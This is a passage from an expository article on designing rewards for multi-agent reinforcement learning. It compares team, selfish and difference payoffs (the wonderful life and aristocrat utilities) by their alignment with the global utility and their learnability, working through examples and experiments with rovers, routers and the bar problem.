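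Setting this product equal to 1/4 and solving for m gives the bound. With fewer trials, the algorithm reaches 1 − 2ε on less than a quarter of the problems. Its average score is then below 1/4 + 3/4 · (1 − 2ε), which is less than 1 − ε, so it must miss the target on at least one problem. The bound also holds for randomised algorithms, because a randomised algorithm is a mixture of deterministic ones, and the same limit on the average applies to the mixture.

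Bagnell and Ng illustrate the result with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, and write that learning may take on the order of 100,000 days, or 274 years. Their formula gives only about 2,780 days, or less than eight years. The larger figure leaves out the formula's factor of 0.32 and its logarithm. However, a simple method for their problem, which switches one light at a time and keeps the change if the global reward rises, does take about 100,000 days. The best possible algorithm therefore needs between about 2,780 and 100,000 trials.

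For 100 agents, the bound is 7 trials and the simple method takes about 100. The earlier example needed 400 rounds because every agent explored at random at the same time.

The bound applies to algorithms that receive only the value of the global reward G after each trial. If the designer can also compute G for actions the agents did not take, payoffs can carry more information, and the bound no longer applies.

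### What local rewards add

In the same problem, agents that see their own local rewards need only two trials, no matter how many agents there are. Each agent tries one action, then the other, and keeps the one that earned a reward of 1.

Bagnell and Ng prove a more general result for systems where each agent has its own state, and its next state depends only on its action and the states of a limited number of neighbours. Their algorithm first runs an exploration policy that has some minimum chance of producing every local combination of states and actions. It uses the recorded data to estimate how each agent's state changes and what rewards each agent receives, then searches this estimated model for the policy with the highest global reward. With everything else fixed, on the order of log n trials are enough to find a nearly optimal policy.

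The number of trials needed grows slowly with the number of agents because each trial provides data about every agent at once. More agents mean more estimates that could be wrong, but each estimate's probability of being wrong falls exponentially with the number of trials. For example, suppose the right action earns 1 with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. Each agent tries one action repeatedly and keeps it if it earns 1 more than half the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, 50 trials give 400 agents a 95 per cent chance of all choosing correctly, and 81 trials are enough for 100,000 agents.

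The assumptions exclude many coupled systems. The required number of trials can rise exponentially with the size of the neighbourhoods, which can be large in the road network because every car on a narrow road delays all the others on it. Bagnell and Ng call the exploration policy "a fairly strong assumption", though they add that agents can always act randomly instead, which would take many more trials. Searching the estimated model may also take a lot of computation.

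They tested the effect of local rewards on up to 400 independent agents with the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. One algorithm estimated the agents' local rewards by a least-squares fit to the global reward. The other estimated them directly from the local rewards and needed fewer samples. With 400 agents, the least-squares method must estimate 400 unknown effects from one equation per trial, so it needs at least 400 trials to determine them all. They give the target as a quarter of the optimal reward, but random choices already earn more than that, so they presumably mean a reward within a quarter of the optimum.

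In both the theorem and this test, the algorithm uses local rewards as data but still searches for the policy with the highest global reward. Agents that use local rewards as their payoffs may learn just as fast, but they may learn the wrong behaviour. Bagnell and Ng tested such payoffs on a ring of computers that fail at random, and fail more often when a neighbour has failed. The agents decide which machines to reboot, and G depends on how many are running. With the global reward, the number of samples needed rose roughly in proportion to the number of machines. With rewards from each machine's own neighbourhood, it stayed about the same, even with more than 100 machines. But Bagnell and Ng warn that these local learners may not converge to the best cooperative policy. An agent rewarded only for its own neighbourhood ignores failures that spread further round the ring.

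### Sample costs in work from 2025 and 2026

Many current systems learn by policy gradients, which make an action more likely when high payoffs follow it. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) splits the variance of one agent's gradient estimate under a shared reward into two parts. One comes from the agent's own exploration, and the other grows in proportion to the number of other agents. In a simple congestion game, Yang and Liu measured a variance of 8.9 with 5 agents and 5,700 with 1,500 agents.

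Yang and Liu's remedy adds a term to each agent's update that shows whether its action moves the system towards a reference state. In cloud computing, for example, the reference state can be a well-balanced server load calculated from a queueing model. The variance of this term levelled off at about 2. With two agents assigning jobs to servers, the method did about as well as the standard methods MAPPO and IPPO. With ten agents, it scored −9.7, against −29.4 and −28.7 for the standard methods, which had trained 2.5 times as long. Yang and Liu also prove that the number of iterations needed does not depend on the number of agents.

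That result depends heavily on the reference. Yang and Liu assume that moving towards it always improves the expected return, and a designer has to check this for each system, as with an aligned payoff. The best weight on the reference also approaches 1 as the number of agents grows, so in a very large system the agents would learn almost entirely from the reference rather than from G.

Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, reduce the noise by tracking which agents can affect which others, and how soon. An agent's update leaves out another agent's rewards until its own action could have influenced them. This removes noise without changing the expected update, so the agents still learn to raise the total reward. If no agent affects any other, the bound on the number of trials grows with N² for N agents, instead of N³ for the ordinary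 method. If every agent directly affects every other, both bounds grow with N⁴. All these bounds grow much faster than Bagnell and Ng's, which grows with log N, partly because Le and Ta require a given accuracy for the agents' total reward, while Bagnell and Ng require it for the average.

The designer may not know which agents affect each other, so Le and Ta also learn the graph from data. On a foraging game, IPPO scored 0.89 with a learned graph, 0.66 with local rewards and 0.68 with the global reward. On a simplified version of StarCraft battles, the learned graph did not improve results. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a related result, that leaving out the rewards of unrelated agents reduces variance. But Le and Ta point out that its method leaves out only agents that an action can never affect, even indirectly, so it cannot help where all agents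 are eventually connected.

Another way to limit the data needed for learning is to sample the agents. In *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026), a global agent learns from a sample of k local agents. The bound on the data it needs depends on k rather than the total number of agents, but the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√k. If each local agent has two possible states, halving the error requires sampling four times as many agents and raises the bound roughly a thousandfold.

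Noise also grows with team size among language models. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), an estimate of how the result would change without a given agent had 0.41 times the noise of the shared reward in teams of three, and 0.09 times in teams of nine. In the teams of nine, identical copies of an agent learned from different payoffs, and the copy that learned from this estimate beat the copy that learned from the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. With three agents, the shared reward was about 1.4 times as noisy as a different estimate, but using that estimate did not improve training. A small gain in learnability may therefore make no practical difference.

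### When alignment and learnability conflict

A perfectly learnable payoff, which depends only on the agent's own action, can be aligned only if G ranks that agent's actions in the same order whatever the other agents do. This is true for the number of ones and for the ten drivers at the freeway, where each driver who enters immediately lowers G by 6. For the drivers, a payoff of −6 for entering immediately and 0 for waiting would meet both requirements perfectly. But a designer who already knows the right order for every agent could program the best actions without any learning.

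In most coupled systems, the right order of an agent's actions depends on the other agents, as it does on the roads. Wolpert and Tumer's product of two numbers, G = xy, is another example. Suppose one agent controls x, another controls y, both numbers lie between −1 and 1, and the first agent's payoff is x. When y is negative, raising x raises this payoff but lowers G. A payoff of −x has the same problem when y is positive. If y is equally likely to be positive or negative, no payoff that depends on x alone can agree with G on more than half of the changes in x.

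The damage this does depends on where the agents settle. If their payoffs are x and y, both agents soon choose 1, and G is at its maximum of 1. If their payoffs are x and −y, they settle just as quickly at 1 and −1, and G is at its minimum of −1. Both pairs of payoffs agree with G half the time across all states. But in the final state, any change that one agent makes alone moves its payoff and G in the same direction if the payoffs are x and y, and in opposite directions if they are x and −y.

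Wolpert and Tumer's advice to favour alignment near an equilibrium follows from this. Early in training, a payoff that is easy to learn from and usually right can move the agents quickly in a good direction. Later, any disagreement with G affects where they stop. Yang and Liu follow a similar plan in their job-scheduling experiments with up to 50 agents. They start with a weight of 0.9 on the low-noise reference term, then reduce it to 0.2 so that the agents learn mostly from the true return. In tests with fixed weights and 50 agents, higher weights sped up early learning, but a weight of 0.2 gave a slightly better best score than 0.8 (−8.75 against −9.04). Switching to an exactly aligned payoff helps only if the agents can still learn from it. With 100 agents or more, the shared return was too noisy, so Yang and Liu kept the weight at 0.9 throughout.

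A designer can also train a payoff to be more learnable. Kim and colleagues learn weights that separate the features an agent influences from those that mainly reflect the other agents, and adjust the weights to increase the agent's share of the changes in value. The designer then needs to check alignment separately, because the easiest way to raise learnability is to leave the other agents out of the payoff.

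### What learnability leaves out

Wolpert and Tumer offer learnability as a guide for choosing payoffs, and do not expect it to predict how well a particular agent will learn. It leaves out, for example, how often the agent tries each action. Suppose the 100 agents have mostly settled on action 1 and each tries action 0 in only 5 per cent of rounds. The standard deviation that the other agents add to the team payoff then falls from 5.0 to 2.2, but each agent has far fewer trials of action 0 to learn from. These two effects cancel exactly, so the agent still needs about 400 rounds to tell the actions apart.

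How well agents learn also depends on the learning algorithm. In Bagnell and Ng's test with independent agents, a gradient-based method did significantly worse than the least-squares method, although both learned from the same global reward.

When a payoff is delayed, the agent's own other decisions add noise to it. *Critical-State RL* (2026) analyses a single agent that makes K decisions and receives one shared reward. If the decisions contribute independent noise of equal size, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to K. Suppose each of the 100 agents makes ten choices before it sees the total number of ones. The total then depends on 999 choices besides the one being evaluated, and the number of rounds needed rises from 400 to 4,000. Yet if the designer treats an agent's ten choices as one action, the learnability of the team payoff falls only from 0.13 to 0.10.

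The ratio also assumes that the other agents' behaviour follows a fixed pattern, but they are learning too. If the other 99 agents move from choosing 1 half the time to choosing it 95 per cent of the time, the team payoff rises by about 45, whatever the remaining agent does. If that agent mostly tried 0 in the early rounds and 1 in the later ones, it would attribute most of the rise to its own switch. It would correctly learn to choose 1, but only by accident, because an agent that tried 1 first and 0 later would learn to choose 0.

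## Building a payoff that meets both requirements

The team payoff is exactly aligned with G, but it also rises and falls with everything the other agents do. A designer can keep the alignment and remove much of this noise by subtracting a baseline that depends only on the other agents' actions. The result is a difference payoff:

D(a, r) = G(a, r) − b(r)

As before, a is the agent's action and r stands for the actions of all the other agents. The baseline b can be any function of r alone.

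The proof that this payoff is aligned takes two lines. If the agent switches from a′ to a and the others do not change, the baseline cancels:

D(a, r) − D(a′, r) = [G(a, r) − b(r)] − [G(a′, r) − b(r)]
= G(a, r) − G(a′, r)

When an agent changes its action, its payoff changes by exactly as much as G, although the sign condition only requires the two to change in the same direction. On the road network, for example, if the difference payoff is based on total driving time, the payoff of the driver who makes the helpful switch rises by the full 34.99 driver-minutes that the switch saves.

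### When subtraction makes learning easier

Subtracting b(r) leaves the agent's own effect on its payoff unchanged, so learnability can rise only if the other agents' effect becomes smaller. Wolpert and colleagues express the gain as a ratio of slopes:

λ(D) / λ(G) = ‖∂G/∂r‖ / ‖∂G/∂r − ∂b/∂r‖

The ratio is large when the other agents affect the baseline almost exactly as they affect G. This is likely when the baseline differs from G in only a small part of a large system.

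The example with 100 agents, where G is the number of ones, is the ideal case. If an agent's payoff is G minus the number of ones among the other 99, it depends only on that agent's own choice. The agent can then learn which action is better by trying each once, instead of needing about 400 rounds.

Subtraction achieves little when the other agents' effect on G depends mainly on what this agent does. A poor baseline can even add more noise than it removes, though the payoff stays aligned. In the earlier example G = xy, where the agent controls x, G is 0 for every y at x = 0, so subtracting that value changes nothing. At x = −1, G is −y, and subtracting it gives a payoff of (x + 1)y. When x is 0.1, this payoff's slope in y is 1.1 instead of 0.1, which makes it only one eleventh as learnable as G.

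### Clamping the agent to a fixed action

The simplest way to get a baseline is to recalculate G with the agent's action replaced by a fixed action c. Wolpert and Tumer call this replacement clamping, and they call the resulting payoff the wonderful life utility:

D(a, r) = G(a, r) − G(c, r)

The name refers to Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, whose hero sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born. If c means "absent", the payoff is the agent's contribution to G, and it closely resembles the Groves payments that economists use. But the proof of alignment holds for any fixed c.

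In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer write each action as a row of numbers with one place for each option. An agent that takes the last of three options has the row (0, 0, 1), and clamping that row to (0, 0, 0) removes the agent from the system. The designer can also clamp the row to one of the agent's real options, or to a row that matches no real action, provided that G has a value there. Wolpert points out in *Theory of Collective Intelligence* (2003) that where the formula for G gives no value, the designer can choose one freely.

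The choice of c can greatly affect performance. In a simulation by Wolpert and colleagues, 100 agents each chose three of four music formats. G depended on the agents' tastes, on whether neighbours chose the same formats, and on prices, which fell as a format became more popular. The payoff that clamped an agent to all four formats outperformed the one that clamped it to none by over two orders of magnitude, according to their summary. A likely reason is that "all four" is closer to what agents do. An agent that chooses all formats equally often includes each one with probability 0.75, which is closer to always including it (1) than to never including it (0).

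Removing an agent may also put the rest of the system in an unfamiliar situation. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several regional agents each pass their findings to a global agent that writes the report. One version of the training rewarded a regional agent by how much the report's score fell when the global agent wrote it again without that agent's findings. Part of the change in score then reflects how well the global agent handles an input it never receives in normal use. The payoff stays aligned because the baseline doesn't depend on what the missing agent wrote, but the baseline may track G poorly.

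*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) also notes that choosing a default action can be problematic. A designer can avoid this choice by averaging over all the agent's possible actions.

### Why the average leaves the least variance

Suppose the agent takes action a′ with probability p(a′), independently of the other agents. For each combination r of their actions, the average value of G is

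m(r) = Σ p(a′) · G(a′, r)

Wolpert and Tumer call the payoff with this baseline, G(a, r) − m(r), the aristocrat utility, because it measures how much better or worse the agent's actual action is than its average one. It has the smallest variance of all difference payoffs.

To see why, keep r fixed and let the agent draw its action at random. For any baseline b, the mean squared payoff is

E[(G − b)²] = E[(G − m)²] + (m − b)²

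The expansion also contains the term 2(m − b) · E[G − m], but this is zero because m is the average of G. The designer has no influence over E[(G − m)²], which comes from the agent's own choice. The other term is smallest when b equals m. Repeating this for every r splits the total variance of the payoff in the same way:

Var(D) = E[Var(G | r)] + Var(m − b)

The last term is zero only if b equals m plus a constant. The team payoff has no baseline, so by the same formula, a difference payoff has less variance than the team payoff only if m − b varies less than m does.

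Some of the remaining variance is useful because it comes from the difference between the average payoffs of good and bad actions. The choice of baseline doesn't change that difference, so the baseline that minimises the total variance also minimises the noise. Wolpert proves the corresponding result for a version of learnability defined as the difference between two actions' expected payoffs divided by the standard deviation caused by uncertainty about the other agents.

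In the game with A and B, averaging can be better than clamping to either action. Suppose each agent chooses A and B equally often. In the table, agent 1's choice comes first in each pair, and the team payoff is G.

| Baseline for agent 1 | Payoff at (A, A) | Payoff at (B, A) | Payoff at (A, B) | Payoff at (B, B) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (team payoff) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 17.2 |
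| G with agent 1 clamped to A | 0 | −10 | 0 | 5 | 29.7 |
| G with agent 1 clamped to B | 10 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 29.7 |
| Average of G over A and B | 5 | −5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 15.6 |

Under all four payoffs, agent 1 gets 10 more from A than from B when agent 2 chooses A, and 5 more from B than from A when agent 2 chooses B. But clamping to a real action makes the payoff more variable than the team payoff. Even the average baseline makes it only slightly less variable than the team payoff, because most of the variance comes from agent 1's own choice. In the number-of-ones example, where the other agents cause nearly all the variance, the average baseline cuts the variance from 25 to 0.25.

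For policy gradients, the average is no longer exactly the best baseline. These methods multiply each payoff by a factor that is larger for rarer actions, so the baseline should minimise the variance of the product. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) derives the best constant baseline, which is an average that weights each action by its probability times the square of its factor. With two actions and a single adjustable preference between them, each action's weight equals the other action's probability. If an agent chooses 1 in 95 per cent of rounds, the best baseline gives 95 per cent of the weight to the value of G when it chooses 0.

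### What the average costs

Computing an average baseline requires the value of G for every action the agent could have taken. *Look Back* (2026) counts each calculation of G as one interaction with the environment. In its test problem with K agents, clamping takes 1 + K interactions per episode, while COMA, a policy-gradient method with an average baseline, takes 1 + 20K. With 60 agents, that is 61 interactions for clamping and 1,201 for COMA. COMA normally avoids these extra interactions by using a learned baseline.

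The benefit of lower variance can outweigh the drawback. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* tests both kinds of baseline on faulty measuring devices. Each agent decides whether to include one device, and the group tries to find a subset whose errors cancel out. Agents with an average baseline did better than those with a clamped baseline or the team payoff. As the number of devices grew from 100 to 1,000, only the results with the average baseline improved faster than those of random choice. At 1,000 devices, agents with the average baseline achieved a result about twenty times as good as that of a simple search.

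However, maximum learnability does not guarantee the best performance. Wolpert's argument assumes that changing the payoff only shifts each action's payoff distribution and stretches all the distributions by the same factor. He warns that the aristocrat utility may do worse than the team payoff when this assumption is badly wrong. He also notes that some aligned payoffs that are not difference payoffs may be more learnable.

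### The self-consistency problem

The average baseline depends on how often the agent takes each action. Learning from the new payoff changes how often it does so, which makes an average calculated from its earlier behaviour out of date. If the designer keeps updating the average, the agent has to learn from a payoff that keeps changing.

Suppose an agent has three actions that add 0, 1 and 2 to G, whatever the other agents do. At first it nearly always takes the action worth 0, so the baseline is close to 0 and the action worth 1 has a payoff of about 1. Later it nearly always takes the action worth 2, so the baseline rises to about 2 and that action's payoff falls to about 0. Within any single round, the payoffs rank the three actions correctly. But a learner that averages old and new payoffs may get an average of about 1 for the middle action and about 0 for the best one, and so prefer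 the wrong action. A policy-gradient learner that uses each payoff only once avoids this mistake.

One solution is to keep the weights in the average fixed. Any fixed weights give an aligned payoff, and clamping is the special case that puts all the weight on one action. Tumer and colleagues used fixed weights for their token-collecting agents, partly because the full average was impractical to compute. An agent that chooses among four moves at each of ten steps has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. They averaged only over the four moves at the current step, with equal weights. This worked well but no better than clamping, even though the full aristocrat utility is more learnable in theory.

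### Clamping to an average action

Another compromise is to average the agent's actions first and calculate G once, rather than calculate G for each action and average the results. The baseline is then G(ā, r), where ā is the average action. For an agent with three equally likely options, the designer clamps the action to ā = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), as if the agent took a third of each. The designer can fix ā in advance, which removes the self-consistency problem.

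This baseline equals the true average when G is linear in the agent's action, and it is usually close when G is smooth. It can be far off when G has sharp limits. Suppose two bins can each hold 12 units and already contain 6, and an agent has to put a 10-unit item into one of them. Either choice overfills a bin, but the average action puts 5 units into each and overfills neither, so G(ā, r) greatly overestimates the average. The payoff is still aligned, because the subtracted value doesn't depend on the agent's action, but it may be noisier.

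Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, tested this compromise on a version of the bar problem. Each week, 60 agents chose which nights to attend, and the number of nights per agent ranged from one to six across experiments. To compute the payoffs, they clamped an agent to no nights, to all seven, or to an average attendance spread evenly over the week.

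The average clamp did well in every experiment. Clamping to all seven nights did poorly when agents attended only a few nights, but caught up when they attended six, where the two clamps are nearly the same. Clamping to no nights became slightly worse as agents attended more nights, and the team payoff became much worse. The average clamp was also the least sensitive to how randomly the agents explored. Wolpert and Tumer assumed that agents took all actions equally often, and expected this assumption to be less accurate later in training, when agents had specialised.

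The average clamp needs more information, however. When each agent attends one night, clamping it to no nights changes the attendance on that night alone. The other six terms of G cancel, so the agent needs only that night's attendance. The average clamp changes the attendance on all seven nights, so the agent needs all seven figures.

### Effect sets

So far, the other agents' actions have stayed fixed when one agent changes its own, but in many systems they respond. If the designer clamps only the agent's own action and keeps the others' recorded responses, the baseline can change with that action. If it does, it no longer cancels when the agent's payoffs for two actions are compared, and the payoff may not be aligned with the world utility.

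For example, suppose a rover can spend 1 unit of energy to radio the position of a token worth 5. A second rover fetches the token only if it hears the message. G is the value of the tokens collected minus the energy spent on messages. The designer clamps the first rover to silence.

| First rover's action | G | Its payoff if the designer clamps only its message | Its payoff if the designer also clamps the second rover's trip |
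|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the message | 4 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Stays silent | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

If the designer clamps only the message, the baseline still includes the token that the second rover fetched because of the message. The first rover loses 1 by sending a useful message and learns to stay silent. If the designer also clamps the second rover's trip to "no trip", the baseline is 0 whether or not the first rover sends the message, and the payoff is aligned again.

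Wolpert and colleagues use the term "effect set" for everything an agent's action can affect, including the agent's own later actions, other agents' responses, and any further responses to those. The designer clamps the whole set to fixed values. Nothing outside the set changes with the agent's action, so the baseline is the same for every action and the two-line proof holds again.

The designer can calculate this baseline from the recorded history, the function G and the effect set, without simulating the system again. Wolpert and Tumer stress that a clamped history need not be one that the system could produce. For example, a packet may disappear from the record at one router while unrelated traffic continues unchanged, even if no real network would behave that way. A new simulation without the agent's action would also give a valid baseline, but it would require a model of the environment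 and of how every other agent would have responded.

Finding the effect set can be difficult. If the set is too small, the payoff is no longer exactly aligned. Making it too large preserves alignment but makes the payoff less learnable, because the designer clamps parts of the system that would have helped to cancel noise. In the extreme case, the designer clamps every agent at every step, so the baseline is a constant and the agent in effect has the team payoff. A designer who is unsure of the set and cares most about alignment should therefore choose a larger one.

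In their routing simulations, Wolpert and Tumer deliberately accepted both kinds of error in estimating the effect set. For each router's decision about packets to one destination, they clamped all traffic to that destination in the same wave of packets, including traffic at distant routers that the decision hardly affected. They also ignored some real effects, such as other routers changing their decisions when they observed different loads. They describe their estimate as "clearly rather poor". Even so, the routing cost per packet was up to 32 per cent higher with shortest-path routing than with these payoffs, although the shortest-path routers had better information about the network. Wolpert and Tumer also suggest deliberately leaving out weak effects that add more noise than useful information.

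An average baseline needs a similar adjustment when agents act one after another. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which each agent sees what earlier agents did. Its baseline is the expected value of G just before the agent acts, averaged over the agent's possible actions and later agents' responses to each one. This baseline depends only on earlier actions, so it cancels as before. If the first rover sends its message half the time, the baseline is 2, and the rover's payoff is 2 for sending the message and −2 for staying silent.

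Deshmukh and colleagues prove that, among baselines that depend only on earlier actions, this one gives the smallest mean squared payoff after averaging the payoff over later agents' responses. The proof expands the square in the same way as for agents that act simultaneously. Unlike clamping, this baseline requires the designer to know how later agents would respond.

### Two agents on six squares

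A small example from Tumer and colleagues shows how a difference payoff can remove a bad equilibrium. Six squares in a row are numbered 1 to 6. Agent 1 starts on square 1 and agent 2 on square 4. A token worth 10 lies on square 3 and a token worth 5 on square 6. Each agent moves left or right twice. The first agent to reach a token removes it, and G is the total value of the tokens they collect.

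With selfish payoffs, agent 2 takes the token worth 10 by moving left on its first step. Agent 1 moves right twice and reaches square 3 one step too late. Agent 1 cannot reach any other token and agent 2 cannot get more than 10, so this is a Nash equilibrium, with G = 10. In the best plan, both agents move right twice, and agent 1 collects 10 while agent 2 collects 5.

The difference payoffs here clamp each agent to "absent". The designer removes one agent, keeps the other's recorded path and counts the tokens again. The designer can reuse the recorded path because each agent chooses its moves based only on its own position, so one agent's moves do not change the other's during an episode.

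| Joint plan | G | Selfish payoff, agent 1 | Selfish payoff, agent 2 | Difference payoff, agent 1 | Difference payoff, agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 moves right twice, agent 2 moves left first | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Both agents move right twice | 15 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

In the selfish equilibrium, agent 2's difference payoff is 0 even though it collects a token worth 10. Without agent 2, agent 1 would have collected that token on its second move, and G would still have been 10. Agent 2's total of 0 is made up of 10 on the first move and −10 on the second, when agent 1 arrives at an empty square. Agent 1's difference payoff is also 0, because it collects nothing.

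If agent 2 moves right twice instead, its difference payoff rises from 0 to 5, the same increase as in G. Once both agents move right, neither can gain by changing its plan. With selfish payoffs, agent 2 would change its plan to raise its own payoff from 5 to 10, which would lower agent 1's from 10 to 0 and G from 15 to 10.

Tumer and colleagues conclude that agents with difference payoffs will seek the best plan, but the game has another equilibrium that they do not discuss. Suppose agent 1 moves right and then turns back, while agent 2 moves left first. G is then 10, and agent 2's difference payoff is also 10, because nobody else would have collected the token. That payoff would fall to 5 if agent 2 moved right twice. Agent 1 gets 0 whatever it does, so neither agent can gain by changing its plan alone.

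Exploration makes this equilibrium easy to leave, unlike the one at (B, B). When agent 2 happens to start to the right, agent 1 gains 10 by moving right twice, and it loses nothing by doing so at other times. Agent 1 can therefore learn to move right twice. Once it does so in more than half of the episodes, agent 2 also earns more on average by moving right.

### Comparing the payoffs

The choice between these payoffs depends largely on how much of G the designer can calculate for actions that the agents did not take.

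| Payoff | Alignment with G | Learnability | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Only in some systems, such as uncoupled ones | Usually high | The agent's own result |
| Team | Exact | Low in large systems | G for the actual actions |
| Difference payoff with a fixed baseline (wonderful life utility) | Exact if the designer clamps the whole effect set | Usually much higher than the team payoff, but lower if the clamped action is a poor choice | G for the actual history and one clamped history, or only the parts of G that differ between them |
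| Difference payoff with an average baseline (aristocrat utility) | Exact if the average includes later agents' responses | Highest among difference payoffs, under Wolpert's assumptions | G for every possible action of the agent, the probability of each action, and later agents' responses where they matter |

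## Testing payoffs before and during training

A designer can compare candidate payoffs by scoring each one for alignment and learnability before any agent learns, or by training a group of agents with each payoff and seeing which group reaches the highest G. Scoring takes much less computation, but it is useful only if the scores predict the results of training.

### Scoring payoffs for thirty rovers

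Agogino and Tumer ran both tests on the same simulated rovers. Thirty rovers start near the centre of a 100-by-115-unit plane and move for 15 steps. The plane contains points of interest with different values. For each point, only the closest rover's observation counts towards G, and it adds the point's value divided by the squared distance between them. Distances below 5 units count as 5, so a point worth 10 adds 0.4 to G if the closest rover is within 5 units, and 0.1 if it is 10 units away.

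The comparison covered four payoffs: the team payoff, a difference payoff that removes the rover, a selfish payoff that credits a rover with everything it observes as if it were alone, and a short-sighted difference payoff. The short-sighted payoff ignores all other rovers more than 10 units away, so it uses information from less than 3 per cent of the plane.

Before training, the designer estimates each payoff's alignment and learnability in states that randomly moving rovers reach. The designer then groups the scores by two things the rover senses, how much there is to observe nearby and how many other rovers are close, and averages each group to fill one square in a map of the payoff. A square gets a plus for alignment if the payoff agrees with G more often than chance, and a plus for learnability if the rover affects its payoff more than the other rovers do.

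These maps can reveal a fault that an overall average would hide. In one layout, 15 points worth 3 each lay on the left and a single point worth 10 lay on the right. The selfish payoff was well aligned close to the points, but in a strip between the two sides it usually moved in the opposite direction to G. This is probably because a rover leaving the left side loses its own observations there, while G loses little because other rovers still cover those points. G would gain if one rover crossed to the right, but that rover's selfish payoff falls when it sets out. *Multirobot Coordination for Space Exploration* (Yliniemi, Agogino and Tumer, 2014) describes two "bridges" in the map of the short-sighted payoff, where a rover can cross the strip without a penalty.

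### How well the scores predicted training

When Agogino and Tumer trained rovers in this layout, those with the selfish payoff learned quickly but leveled off at a mediocre G. Rovers with the team payoff learned slowly but eventually overtook them. Rovers with the difference payoff did very well, and those with the short-sighted version did even better, because that version was more learnable near the points of interest.

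In a harder setting, 100 points of equal value appeared in new random places every episode. The maps showed much lower alignment for the selfish payoff and much lower learnability for the team payoff. As expected, rovers with the team payoff performed poorly, and those with the selfish payoff got worse as they trained. The difference payoff did best. The short-sighted version still did well but was no longer ahead.

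The maps therefore identified the bad payoffs in both settings. They are less useful for choosing between two good ones, because they don't show how much alignment a designer should give up for a given gain in learnability. Agogino and Tumer also read the maps by eye and published their predictions together with the results, so the match between them is weaker evidence than if the predictions had been made in advance.

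Agogino and Tumer (2008), in *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*, report that in the changing environment the test found good payoffs about a hundred times faster than full simulation. The conclusion of their 2005 paper gives a range of ten to a hundred times. The test speeds up only the choice of payoff, and the designer still has to train the rovers with it.

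Anyone who reuses the rover experiment should check the formula for the difference payoff. The 2005 paper first defines it correctly, but then simplifies it to the full value of every point to which the rover is closest, which is not aligned with G. Suppose one rover is alone near two points worth 3 each and observes both from 5 units away, for a total of 0.24. Another rover observes a point worth 10 from 6 units away, for 0.28. If the first rover leaves its two points and moves to 5 units from the third, its simplified payoff rises from 0.24 to 0.40. But G falls by 0.12, because it gains only 0.12 from the closer observation and loses the original 0.24. Yliniemi and colleagues describe the correct version, which pays a rover only for the improvement over the next-best observation.

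Yliniemi and colleagues also trained rovers that could sense others only within a limited radius. With the difference payoff, results remained good as the radius shrank. With the team payoff, results worsened at first, but were slightly better with a very small radius than with a moderate one. They explain that rovers which can't sense each other behave more like selfish ones. A designer should therefore run the tests with the sensors the agents will have.

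### A bar with too many visitors

In the bar experiment of Wolpert and colleagues, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to attend. A night with y visitors is worth y·exp(−y/6), and G is the sum of these values over the seven nights. Each agent keeps an estimate of the payoff it can expect from each night, updates the estimate for the night it attended, and usually picks a night with a high estimate. Its choices become less random over time.

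Wolpert and colleagues compared three payoffs: the team payoff, a difference payoff that removes the agent, and an equal split of each night's value among that night's visitors. They ran each version 50 times and published a typical attendance pattern for week 2,000.

| Payoff | Typical attendance in week 2,000 | Reported average world reward | Recomputed from attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference payoff | 6 agents on each of six nights, 132 on the other | 13.05 | 13.24 |
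| Team payoff | – | 6.01 | – |
| Equal share | about 24 agents every night | 3.25 | 3.08 |

With the difference payoff, the six quiet nights contribute 6 · 6e⁻¹ = 13.24 and the crowded night adds almost nothing, which is the best possible result. With equal shares, seven nights of 24 visitors contribute 7 · 24e⁻⁴ = 3.08. The reported figures differ slightly from these recomputed ones, probably because actual attendance varied a little around these patterns.

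Agents that chose nights at random would average about 3.50, so agents with equal shares did worse than if they had learned nothing. On nights this crowded, uneven attendance is better for G than even attendance, but equal shares push the agents towards an even split. An agent on a night with 24 visitors gets exp(−24/6) = 0.0183. If it moved to another night with 24 visitors, that night would have 25 and the agent would get 0.0155, so it stays, even though the move would raise G by 0.006.

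The difference payoff instead keeps agents on the crowded night, which is best for G. An agent there contributes practically nothing, so its payoff is about 0. If it moved to a night with six visitors, that night's value would drop from 2.207 to 2.180 and the agent's payoff would be −0.027. With equal shares, the same move would raise its payoff from practically 0 to 0.31, so agents would leave the crowded night and the best pattern would not last.

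With the team payoff, the agents also reached the best possible G eventually, but only after 6,500 weeks. In the version where only one night counts, equal shares give every agent a reason to attend that night. If all 168 attended, G would be practically zero.

The 1999 experiment used the same learning settings for all three payoffs, which may have favored the difference payoff. Wolpert and Tumer partly resolved this doubt in their later test of clamping choices with 60 agents, where they averaged 20 runs and used the best randomness setting for each payoff. The team payoff needed a randomness setting about ten times as high as the difference payoffs did, worked over a narrower range of settings than the average clamp, and still performed poorly.

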